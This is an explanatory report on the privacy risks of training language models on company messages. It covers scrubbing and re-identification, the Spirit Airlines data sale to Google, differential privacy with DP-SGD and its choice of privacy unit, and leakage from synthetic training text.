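As a compromise, the software can give Owen a new label in each thread, which keeps each conversation readable but breaks the link to his payroll record. It can also replace real names with realistic invented ones, so that Owen becomes Martin Reeve. If the detector misses a real name, an attacker can't easily tell it from the invented ones, whereas every missed name stands out among visible labels such as Person_203.

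### People recognisable from context

A message can still identify someone after names and places are removed. A cleaned message might read, "[PERSON] missed the [PLACE] audit because of the hip operation, so the works council met without its chair." Anyone at the company can say who chairs the works council. Each detail in a message may fit many people, but few people fit them all. In a company of 3,000 employees, perhaps 200 work at Leeds, 12 of those are managers, and one of the 12 had an operation in May. Researchers call such details quasi-identifiers, and a detector built to find names is not designed to mark them.

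Working through these clues used to take an investigator a long time, which limited how many people an attacker could identify. Language models can automate the work. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles and ran two similar tests on Reddit users. Their system extracted biographical details and interests from a person's posts, searched for similar profiles and then had a language model compare the likeliest candidates. When set so that 90 per cent of the matches it gave were correct, the system found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

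Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) examines interviews with scientists about their use of AI in research, which Anthropic had published without the scientists' names. Li used ordinary commercial models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. In some cases, this identified the interviewee.

Both experiments depended on matching details to public information, so a scientist who describes a published project is easier to identify than a payroll clerk with no online profile. But a company archive usually holds far more text about each person than one interview does, and colleagues can match details in the messages to what they already know.

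The danger also depends on what the attacker can see. Staff at a company that buys a cleaned archive could search it directly and combine clues from thousands of messages. Someone who can only query a model trained on the archive must first get the model to reproduce those clues.

### Secrets that contain no name

Scrubbing was developed mainly to protect people, so it often leaves business secrets untouched. Pettifer's cleaned email still contains the price, the site closure and the month. A lawyer's message might say "We should settle before they ask for the old test reports." It contains no name, number or address, but it would be valuable to the other side in the lawsuit. For the same reason, scrubbing did little to protect information about patients' medicines in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

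A company can filter by subject instead, and drop every thread about acquisitions, lawsuits or pay. This works if the subject is easy to recognise and the model doesn't need to learn about it. A model for the sales team, for example, has to learn how colleagues discuss prices, so dropping every thread about prices would remove much of what the company wanted to teach it.

A language model could judge each message separately, but sensitivity often depends on facts outside the message. The price limit in "We go no higher than 42" is secret in February but harmless a year later, when the accounts show the price. Someone who knows the business has to decide what is sensitive, but nobody can read 600 million messages. Vaguer wording can sometimes hide a detail, for example "tens of millions" instead of "42 million", but it would not hide the closure of the Leeds site.

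### The Spirit Airlines archive

Spirit Airlines, a low-cost US carrier, entered bankruptcy proceedings in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. It then auctioned its internal records to raise money for creditors. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) sets out the court filings. Google won the auction on 14 August with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million. The list of assets includes:

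| Records | Number |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams records | 500,000,000 |
| Emails, from 80,000 accounts | 100,000,000 |
| SharePoint and OneDrive items | 37,660,321 |
| Payroll records | 3,426,618 |
| Time card entries | 1,092,000 |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Employee records, going back to 1986 | 175,658 |
| Employee tax forms | 148,018 |

The email count is far below the 1.9 billion SmarterArticles reported, but still comes to an average of 1,250 per account. The list also covers board presentations, litigation files, opinions on the price of proposed mergers and about 30 million lines of source code. It excludes passenger profiles, loyalty accounts and recordings of customers' calls. TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* says legally privileged material is also excluded.

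Mercor's bid for Spirit's data depended on who would clean it. *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026) draws on a court declaration by Dylan Friesner, an investment banker working for Spirit. Mercor offered $5 million if an outside firm cleaned the data, as Google had proposed, and $7 million if it could use its own tools. It later raised the second offer to $10 million. Friesner told the court that the cleaning process and other non-financial factors could be "outcome-determinative", and Spirit chose Google. Mercor may have valued seeing the raw records, or it may have thought its own tools would leave the data more useful.

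### The original scrubbing terms

Under the August agreement, Spirit had to send the records to a contractor, the "Deidentification Agent", before Google received anything. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* stresses Google's influence over this work. Google could designate the contractor, paid for it on top of the purchase price, and could review and comment on the process. The contractor had to certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction. The Next Web calls these terms ordinary commercial drafting, but they fall far short of an independent audit. Google had reason to want personal data removed carefully, since receiving it would expose the company to lawsuits, but it also had reason to want as much detail as possible left in.

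The contractor had to meet two legal standards, even if they would not otherwise have applied. Most records had to meet the California Consumer Privacy Act's standard, under which nobody should reasonably be able to link the data to a particular consumer or use it to infer information about one. Health information had to meet the federal rule for medical records, which requires either removing 18 listed types of identifier or having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Neither standard specifies what share of identifiers software may miss.

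The agreement also required the contractor to preserve "referential integrity across the data set". The Next Web took this to mean that someone could still follow one pseudonymous employee from an email to a support ticket, a code change and a payroll record. Developers of agents want those connections, but an attacker could use them too. A complaint on Teams about a diverted flight might reveal little about its author by itself, but the archive also contains more than five million crew pairings (the sequences of flights assigned to crews), which could narrow the author down to a handful of people.

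Google promised not to intentionally associate the data with any person or household. It could pass the data on if it bound each recipient to the same promise. PPC Land points out that the agreement didn't limit how many times the data could be passed on or require Google to disclose the recipients.

European regulators have moved towards a stricter test of anonymity. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU privacy authorities, adopted guidelines under which data are not anonymous if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual, even without isolating or linking a record. According to PPC Land, data can fail the test if someone can infer that a person's record was used in training (membership inference). The Spirit agreement did not use the European test, and preserving links makes that test harder to pass.

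### The objections and Google's reply

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, which represents Spirit's cabin crew, objected in August, and the court postponed its hearing. According to *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026), the union's main argument was that the contract defined its protections mainly in terms of consumers, although the most revealing records were about staff. The union wanted flight attendants' information excluded, but said it did not want to undo the auction or stop Spirit from earning money from its data.

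It also argued that a record's contents can still be confidential after identifiers are removed. CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction* reports members' fear that the preserved links would let someone reconstruct information about individuals or "small identifiable groups". A message about a pay dispute at one crew base could harm the people there even if no reader could tell which of them wrote it.

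Google replied that it did not want personal information. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in October the company said such information would "either be completely excluded" or go through an independent third party before Google received any data. Google's stated motive is plausible, because a company that wants agents to learn how an airline reschedules a cancelled flight gains little from knowing which flight attendant was on it. The August wording was also somewhat broader than the union's summary suggests, since it excluded anything that counts as personal data under applicable law. California's act treats any resident of the state, including an employee, as a consumer, but Spirit had its headquarters in Florida and the agreement made no explicit provision for staff.

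Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, accused Google of inconsistency. PPC Land reports that in competition disputes, Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals by arguing that anonymising it is close to impossible. The situations differ because rivals would receive the search data, whereas Google would hold the Spirit records itself under a promise not to identify anyone. That difference implies that the protection comes largely from the promise and only partly from the scrubbing. The European Commission found that Google's first proposal for sharing search data removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, which shows how much a very cautious cleaning process can reduce the data's usefulness.

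US bankruptcy law offered the employees little help. A court must sometimes appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, a neutral adviser, before a bankrupt company sells personal information. The statute covers details that individuals gave when obtaining a product or service for personal, family or household use (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consumer privacy ombudsman*), so it does not cover a payroll file. The ombudsman in the Spirit case recommended approval in October and said the two companies had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers (Law360, *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*). She did not assess the risks to employees or third parties, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026).

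Members of Congress took up the employees' case in a letter to both chief executives on 8 October (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They wrote that removing names and addresses "does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous", because AI systems can connect seemingly unrelated pieces of information. They asked the companies to leave out payroll, time cards, training records and any Microsoft 365 content with flight attendants' information. They also wanted a say for workers in the cleaning process, an independent review, a ban on profiling groups of employees and the exclusion of voluntary safety reports. Pilots and other staff file such reports on the understanding that nobody will use them against the author, and the lawmakers feared that a leak would discourage reporting.

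Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) are lawyers at EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the union. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, they argued that even if Google promised not to identify employees, neither the employees nor their union could enforce the promise, because they were not parties to the contract. The lawyers also warned that approval of the sale would encourage other employers to collect more data about staff in case they could one day sell it.

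### The November terms and the court's approval

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google agreed to new terms. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, the terms exclude health and medical data, results of drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. Google also agreed to let an independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, review the cleaned data. It must process the data in a secure environment, keep them confidential and not try to identify anyone. EconoTimes reports that the terms also bar Google from knowingly profiling employees.

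According to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the cleaning contractor must assess the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees from the processed records, and an independent reviewer must examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data. The new review corrects the most obvious weakness of the August agreement, which gave Google the only outside opinion on whether the contractor's work was good enough. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) called the outcome a historic win for workers' privacy.

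The union also made its withdrawal conditional on a court order containing the protections. That partly answers the point about enforcement, since a court can enforce its own orders, but a former flight attendant would first have to discover a violation.

According to Airways, the filing of 9 November still describes a process intended to preserve the links between records. The new terms therefore rely on the reviewer to decide how much linking is safe, and on Google not to exploit the links that remain.

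Excluding a category of records is also easier than removing every mention of a subject. Spirit can hold back its drug-test database without needing software to recognise sensitive details. But a supervisor may have discussed a failed test on Teams, and a flight attendant may have emailed a doctor's note to a scheduler. The archive still includes an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, so removing these mentions depends on the same imperfect detection.

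Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedures for cleaning the data complied with applicable privacy law. He ruled on the procedures rather than a finished data set because the contractor had not yet certified one. The next day, EconoTimes reported that the written order and the transfer were still pending. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a data set, there is another opportunity to connect the data points.

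Most of the argument was about people rather than business secrets. Suppliers negotiated prices with Spirit by email, and other companies discussed mergers with it. The independent review covers the risk of identifying passengers and employees, so a supplier's discount could pass it. Google's duty to keep the data confidential applies to such facts, but a model trained on the emails could memorise the discount and reveal it to the supplier's competitor without anyone at Google intending this.

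## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy changes the training procedure rather than the text. It limits how much any one message can affect the trained model, whatever the message says, so it can protect details that scrubbing misses because nobody recognises them as sensitive, such as a supplier's discount. The limit applies to a chosen unit of data, such as one email. The choice of unit matters as much as the strength of the limit, because colleagues usually mention a secret in more than one email.

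### The definition

Suppose a company trained its model many times on an archive with Pettifer's Harrow email, and many times on the same archive without it. Training involves random choices, so each archive would produce a range of models. Differential privacy requires the two ranges to be so similar that nobody who sees a model can tell with much confidence which archive it came from.

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the exact definition. A training procedure $T$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two adjacent data sets $X$ and $Y$ and any set of outcomes $O$,

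$$P(T(X) \text{ is in } O) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P(T(Y) \text{ is in } O).$$

Adjacent data sets differ in one unit, here Pettifer's email, and the inequality must hold with the two data sets in either order. The set $O$ could contain every model that completes "We will bid 42 million for" with "Harrow". Including the email can make that outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable, plus a small allowance, $\delta$. Engineers set $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of emails, because a program that published one random email from an archive of a million would meet the definition with a $\delta$ of one in a million.

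Epsilon limits how much an attacker can learn from the model. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the company trained on a particular draft, which is odds of 1 to 99. If delta is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can raise those odds only to

$$\text{odds afterwards} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}.$$

Odds of 1 to 99 can rise to 2.7 to 99 (a probability of about 2.7 per cent) at epsilon 1, and to 2,981 to 99 (about 97 per cent) at epsilon 8. The same factor limits extraction. If only one email contains the door code 730418, an attacker who queries a model trained without that email has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. Training on the email can multiply that chance by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

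| Epsilon | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can reach | Chance of getting the door code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.2% |

Training with an epsilon of 8 still gives a random code some protection because an attacker is very unlikely to guess it beforehand. It gives almost no protection to the name of a takeover target, because a rival may already have narrowed the possibilities to a dozen companies.

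*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states two rules that matter once the model is in use. First, no calculation on the finished model can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the training data again. Employees can therefore send the model any number of prompts or inspect its weights without weakening the guarantee. Second, the privacy budgets of successive training runs add up. A company that retrains on its whole archive every month at epsilon 1 reaches a total epsilon of 12 by the end of the year.

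### The training algorithm

The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. The program draws a random batch of emails, giving each email in the archive the same small chance of selection.
2. For each email in the batch, it computes a gradient, a list with one number per trained weight that shows how to change the weights to make that email more probable.
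3. It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$. Engineers call this clipping.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size $B$.
5. It uses the noisy average to update the weights.
6. An accounting program works out how much of the privacy budget the training has used so far.

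For gradients $g_1, \dots, g_B$, the noisy average is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right),$$

where each noise value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller epsilon.

Suppose $C$ and $\sigma$ are both 1. Pettifer's email contains a price and a password that the model can't predict, so its gradient might have a length of 20. Clipping reduces this to 1. The noise in the same direction is typically also about 1, so the noise can hide everything the email contributed. If 300 emails in the batch contain "Please find attached", their clipped gradients may all push the model towards that phrase and could add up to nearly 300, while the noise in that direction is still about 1. The model therefore learns the phrase much more easily than the price or the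 password.

The accounting program calculates epsilon from $\sigma$, the number of steps and the probability that each email enters a batch. If each batch contains about 1,000 emails from an archive of 200,000, Pettifer's email has a 0.5 per cent chance of selection at each step. An attacker cannot tell which steps used it, and this uncertainty lowers the calculated epsilon. The calculation is valid only if the training program draws its batches at random in this way. Many programs instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, which can give weaker protection than the reported epsilon implies.

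Storing a separate gradient for each email takes a lot of memory. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a batch of 1,000 emails would need 4 terabytes. With a LoRA adapter of one million weights, the whole batch needs only 4 gigabytes. Kunwar and Gupta (2026), in *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, describe ghost clipping, which also saves memory by finding the length of each gradient without storing the gradient. A smaller adapter receives less noise in total, although the formal guarantee does not depend on how many weights are trained (*PrivMedChat*, 2026).

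With these savings, private fine-tuning need not take much longer than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for three sizes of GPT-2 and found that each step took 4 to 9 per cent longer with differential privacy. Companies can also use existing software, such as the open-source library JAX Privacy. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes how to use it to tune Google's Gemma models on proprietary data.

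Private pretraining takes far more computation. Google Research's *VaultGemma*, which announces a model pretrained this way, explains that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches. The team used batches of about 518,000 text sequences and ran 2,048 chips in parallel.

### Why attacks fall short of the limit

Epsilon limits what an attacker can learn about a message, even if the attacker knows every other message in the archive, sees the weights after every training step and targets the message that is easiest to detect. An employee using the model through a chat window knows few of the other messages and sees only text from the final model. In tests, attacks therefore usually reveal much less than epsilon would allow.

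*JUMP* (2026) tested membership inference on a diffusion language model fine-tuned on scientific papers. Without differential privacy, the attack scored a training text above an unused one 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With differential privacy at epsilon 20, this fell to 52 per cent, although the formal limit at that setting allows the attacker's odds to rise by a factor of up to 485 million.

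Kunwar and Gupta found a similar drop with GPT-2 on the Enron emails, from 95 per cent without differential privacy to between 52 and 58 per cent at epsilons from 0.5 to 5. Part of this drop may come from shorter training, since the private adapters were trained for 15 passes over the emails and the others for up to 200.

An attack can work better when the attacker has data similar to the training data. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) let the attacker train a second model for comparison, in the same way but on a different part of the same data. On Enron emails with LoRA, this attack scored 100 per cent without differential privacy, 73 per cent at epsilon 8 and 52 per cent at epsilon 0.1. With only the public base model for comparison, the attacker scored 55 per cent at epsilon 8. An outsider is unlikely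 to have similar emails to train on, but a former employee or the buyer of part of the archive might.

Marek and colleagues conclude that epsilon 8 leaves data vulnerable and recommend values below 0.1, but some of their evidence is doubtful. With full fine-tuning on the Enron emails, the attack scored 66 per cent at epsilon 0.1. If the team split training and unused emails at random and delta was negligible, no attack should average more than about 55 per cent at that setting. (Swapping a training email for an unused one corresponds to an epsilon of at most 0.2, and odds of $e^{0.2}$ to 1 are equivalent to about 55 per cent.) Some of the excess may come from the design of the test. The LoRA results are consistent with the limit and show a real risk at epsilon 8.

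A company that chooses epsilon 8 therefore relies mainly on current attacks being weak, and attacks may improve. At epsilon 1 or below, the formal limit itself gives meaningful protection, but only for the unit the company has chosen.

### The unit of privacy

Suppose 20 emails discuss the Harrow bid, and training protects each of them at epsilon 0.5. To find the protection for the bid as a whole, imagine removing the emails one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{0.5}$, so removing all 20 can change it by

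$$\left(e^{0.5}\right)^{20} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

The combined epsilon is 10, so a 1 per cent suspicion about the bid could rise to 99.6 per cent. Researchers call this rule group privacy. If each unit has a budget of $\varepsilon$, a group of $k$ units has a budget of $k\varepsilon$. Delta grows by a factor of $(e^{k\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$, which is about 34,000 here, so a delta of one in a million becomes 3.4 per cent. More precise calculations for DP-SGD can give a smaller combined budget, but protection still weakens as more emails mention the bid. Under the simple rule, a combined epsilon of 1 would require an epsilon of 0.05 for each email, which would take much more noise.

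A larger unit can cover all 20 emails at once. The table applies each choice to the Harrow bid.

| Unit | What one budget covers | What can still reveal the bid |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Pettifer's original email | Replies, forwards and Slack messages |
| One thread | The email and all its replies | Other threads and other systems |
| One sender | Everything Pettifer wrote | What the lawyer and the head of personnel wrote |
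| Sender and recipients | Everything Pettifer sent or received | Messages between other people |
| One department | Everything the finance staff wrote | Messages from the legal and personnel departments |

Per-message protection suits a door code that one person sent once. Per-thread protection suits a question about sick leave that two people settle in a single exchange. A takeover needs a larger unit of protection because people discuss it in separate conversations for months.

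Sender-level protection also has a weakness when an email reveals something private about its recipient. Ganesh and colleagues imagine that Alice emails Bob to wish him a good recovery from surgery. The email counts as Alice's, so a guarantee covering everything Bob wrote does not cover this secret about him. They propose counting each email towards its sender and all its recipients. The model would then be nearly the same even if someone replaced the text of every email Bob had sent or received.

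To provide this protection, the training program has to limit how many emails it uses that involve any one person. If the limit is ten, an announcement to 400 people takes one of the ten places for each of them, while a note between two colleagues does so for only two people. The selection method therefore favours messages between few people, and the model is trained on fewer of the wide discussions that might teach it how the company works. The guarantee covers what the emails say but not who wrote to whom.

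Protecting a whole department requires too much noise. Suppose an adapter has 500,000 numbers and $\sigma$ is 1. The combined noise has a length of about $\sqrt{500{,}000} \approx 707$ times the clipping limit. Averaging over a batch of 1,000 senders reduces this to 0.7 times the limit. A company with 12 departments can average over only 12 units, which leaves noise about 59 times as long as the largest possible signal. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) reports more generally that the accuracy lost to privacy protection falls as the number of users grows.

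Many experiments apply differential privacy to a unit of text that means little in an office. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model whose guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training program packs several short documents into one sequence and splits long ones across several. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate unit with its own privacy budget. In an archive full of forwarded mail, the most copied secrets would therefore get the weakest protection. Even when protection applied to single sentences, Lukas and colleagues recovered about 3 per cent of the identifiers in court cases.

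### Protecting each sender in the Enron emails

Chua and colleagues tested sender-level protection on real corporate messages. After cleaning the Enron corpus, they had 240,173 emails for training. They made a separate record for each person copied on a message. They also deleted forwarded emails, because they contain someone else's words and would have complicated the privacy calculation. This removed one of the main ways a secret spreads from one sender to another.

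Senders had an average of 13 emails in the data, but the median was two and the maximum was 5,049. If each email had an epsilon of 0.5, the simple group rule would give the median sender an epsilon of 1 and the most frequent sender an epsilon of more than 2,500, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Sender-level training gives both senders the same epsilon.

The team compared two ways of doing this. The first keeps at most a fixed number of emails per sender, such as ten, and adds enough noise to protect all of them together. The second draws a batch of senders at each step, averages the gradients from several of each sender's emails, and clips that average. It can use different emails at different steps, so it doesn't have to discard most of a frequent sender's emails before training.

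The second method was slightly better at every epsilon tested, but both made the model much less accurate. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 18.6 without noise. With the second method, it rose to 28.3 at epsilon 8 and 33.4 at epsilon 1. On summaries of books, where the unit was one book, perplexity rose only from 24.1 to 27.3 at epsilon 1, so the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the data.

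These Enron results may be too favourable for a typical company. The averages imply about 18,000 senders, but the corpus comes from only about 150 mailboxes, so most senders must be people who wrote to the mailbox owners. A company that trains only on mail from its own 300 employees has far fewer senders to hide each person among. It would need to add more noise for the same guarantee or accept a larger epsilon.

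Chua and colleagues also shuffled the senders or emails, but calculated epsilon as if they had drawn each batch independently. They acknowledge that this can make a substantial difference to epsilon. The comparison between their two methods is still useful, but a company should not treat their epsilons as exact.

### The loss of accuracy

Kunwar and Gupta also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Enron emails with LoRA, but protected each training record separately. Their results give a rough idea of how much harder it is to protect a sender than a single record.

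| Protected unit | No privacy | Epsilon 3 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record (Kunwar and Gupta) | 18.8 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| One sender (Chua and colleagues) | 18.6 | 31.0 | 33.4 | 35.1 |

The figures are perplexities, and the two teams prepared the emails differently. Even so, most of the loss at epsilon 3 appears with record-level protection, and sender-level protection adds less. Better adapters can recover some of the loss. Kunwar and Gupta tested an adapter that stores the correction as a chain of small tables, with about an eighth as many numbers as their LoRA adapters. At epsilon 0.5, perplexity was 27.5 with this adapter and 29.3 with LoRA.

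The loss also occurs on practical tasks. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which private fine-tuning with LoRA lowered scores by several points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

Perplexity can also fail to reveal factual errors. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee applied to each sequence of 512 tokens. They asked the model to write articles from their titles and had another model check each claim against the original. For articles about AI products newer than GPT-J, 37.7 per cent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent at epsilon 16 and 31.6 per cent at epsilon 8. The figure before fine-tuning was 32.9 per cent, so training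 at epsilon 8 had added no measurable knowledge of these products. Human graders also found more unsupported claims from the private model at epsilon 16 than from the ordinary one.

The privately tuned models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one on individual science topics, but they produced more false claims. A company that judges its private model by perplexity alone could miss this problem. If Owen uses such a model to write a letter about pay, it is less likely than an ordinary model to include the real figure from the pay review, but more likely to make one up. Owen might then promise his engineers a rise that nobody approved.

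Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only after the fact had recurred several times, and at stricter privacy settings it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. This limit applies to a company's useful facts as well as its secrets, so a repair procedure that one engineer explained in one email is as hard for the model to learn as a password.

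VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, shows how much performance a model loses when it is pretrained with differential privacy. Its training used an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in ten billion. Its developers compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
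|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest loss relative to Gemma 3 was in general knowledge, which fits the finding that private models have trouble learning individual facts. When the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. The earlier Gemma models all reproduced some training text.

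VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pretraining text, so a company that fine-tunes it on workplace messages without differential privacy gets no protection for those messages. When Noor and colleagues tested a fine-tuned VaultGemma, it reproduced nearly half of the most repeated strings. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy can protect the messages, but it cannot remove anything the model memorised in pretraining.

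### Secrets that belong to several people

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that language has no natural unit of privacy. In their main example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Protecting everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's messages unprotected, and protecting every conversation she took part in still leaves out the one between Bob and Charlie. A differential privacy guarantee can therefore hold for Alice's data without keeping her divorce secret.

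They also point out that a secret doesn't become less sensitive because more people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of financial and legal documents, for a year before publication. They exchanged many confidential messages about it, but group privacy gives the weakest protection to information that many people discuss. Similarly, if 40 managers mention a planned site closure in 500 emails, DP-SGD cannot distinguish it from a product name that 40 salespeople mention in 500 emails.

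Brown and colleagues would ideally protect each secret, so that training would produce nearly the same model if nobody had ever mentioned the divorce. To do this, a company would have to find every message that refers to the secret, including hints and paraphrases. Differential privacy is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to judge which messages refer to a secret. A company that could find every message about Harrow could leave them all out of training.

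Counting each email towards its recipients, as Ganesh and colleagues propose, solves part of the problem. It covers what Alice wrote to Bob and what Bob wrote back. It also covers a secret that Pettifer discusses only with the lawyer and the head of personnel, as long as Pettifer sends or receives every message about it. It does not cover messages that the lawyer exchanges with an outside bank.

Another reply is that imperfect protection is better than none. Brown and colleagues accept that training with differential privacy is safer than training without it, and that actual leakage is often well below the formal limit. They object to presenting the guarantee as a promise that people's secrets are safe. They conclude that developers should train language models on text intended for the public, and tune them further on a user's private text only for that user's own use. For most companies,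 that would rule out a shared model trained on staff email.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft object to differential privacy on practical grounds. They argue that epsilon often has to be large for the model to stay useful. They also argue that much of the information an employee is not allowed to see consists of many related records, such as everything in the personnel files, and that protecting them together would make the model too inaccurate to deploy.

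They report no experiment to support this objection, and the Enron results suggest it is too pessimistic for some secrets. Differential privacy can protect a password or a diagnosis that appears in one or two emails, and a company can extend the guarantee to everything one person wrote if it has thousands of senders and accepts a less accurate model. The objection is persuasive for a whole department's records, because a company has too few departments to hide one among the others.

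The attacks by Marek and colleagues and by Kunwar and Gupta also leave this objection largely unanswered. Both teams tested whether a model had trained on particular texts, and Marek and colleagues also planted canaries, but neither team asked a privately tuned model about a plan that dozens of emails had discussed in different words. A company could run that test on its own model by choosing a few real projects, counting the messages about each, and checking whether employees outside each project can get the model to reveal it.

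Some developers use differential privacy to train a model that writes artificial messages, then train the final model on those messages. The artificial messages have the same privacy guarantee as the model that wrote them, so the choice of privacy unit matters just as much.

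## Training on synthetic messages instead

A company can use its real messages to generate synthetic ones, then train the working model only on the synthetic messages. If the archive contains thousands of emails about late deliveries, the synthetic version would contain emails on the same subject, with the same tone and layout but different orders, dates and names. The working model could learn how staff apologise to a customer without training on any real complaint.

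A company could produce synthetic text without drawing on its own private messages, by asking a general model to write office emails or by using the Enron emails in place of its own. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that such text may match the real data poorly, and that the match can be hard even to measure. Text modelled on the company's own messages can match much more closely, but it may also contain secrets from those messages.

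### How synthetic text reveals its source

Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature. The generator, the model that writes the artificial messages, is often a language model fine-tuned on the real ones, and it can memorise them like any other fine-tuned model. If it has memorised the Harrow email, it may reproduce it, and the working model then trains on the copy.

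In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) planted five invented secrets, including a street address, among 1.9 million Yelp reviews. When each secret appeared 100 times, a generator trained without differential privacy reproduced four of the five in its synthetic reviews. When each appeared ten times, the generator reproduced none, but it still ranked the true secrets first among 10,000 similar candidates.

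Another common method is to have a model rewrite each message without names or copied sentences. This gives no guarantee either, since a rewritten version of Pettifer's email could still mention a 42 million bid for a toolmaker.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check synthetic text from any method for leaks. The company sets aside a random half of its messages and trains the generator on the rest. It then searches the synthetic text for details that occur in only one real message, such as a mobile number. A match with a set-aside message is normally a coincidence, so the number of these matches shows how many matches with the training messages to expect by chance. In one financial data set, 271 of 763 matching identifiers were coincidences, so counting every match would have greatly overstated the leakage. A coincidence can still cause trouble,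 however, if a synthetic email contains someone's real number.

Synthetic text can also reveal what the generator trained on without copying any identifier. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews and on news articles, with 12 copies of each of about 500 canaries. They then tried to tell these canaries from 500 unused ones by looking only at the synthetic text. Their best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words. For the Harrow email, one such calculation would be

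$$P(\text{42 after bid}) = \frac{\text{occurrences of "bid 42"} + 1}{\text{occurrences of "bid"} + \text{number of different words}}.$$

If "bid" occurs 400 times in synthetic emails that use 9,600 different words, the estimated probability that "42" follows "bid" is 8 in 10,000 when "bid 42" occurs seven times and 1 in 10,000 when it never occurs. The attack multiplies the probabilities for all the word pairs in a canary and compares the product with the products calculated for other generators.

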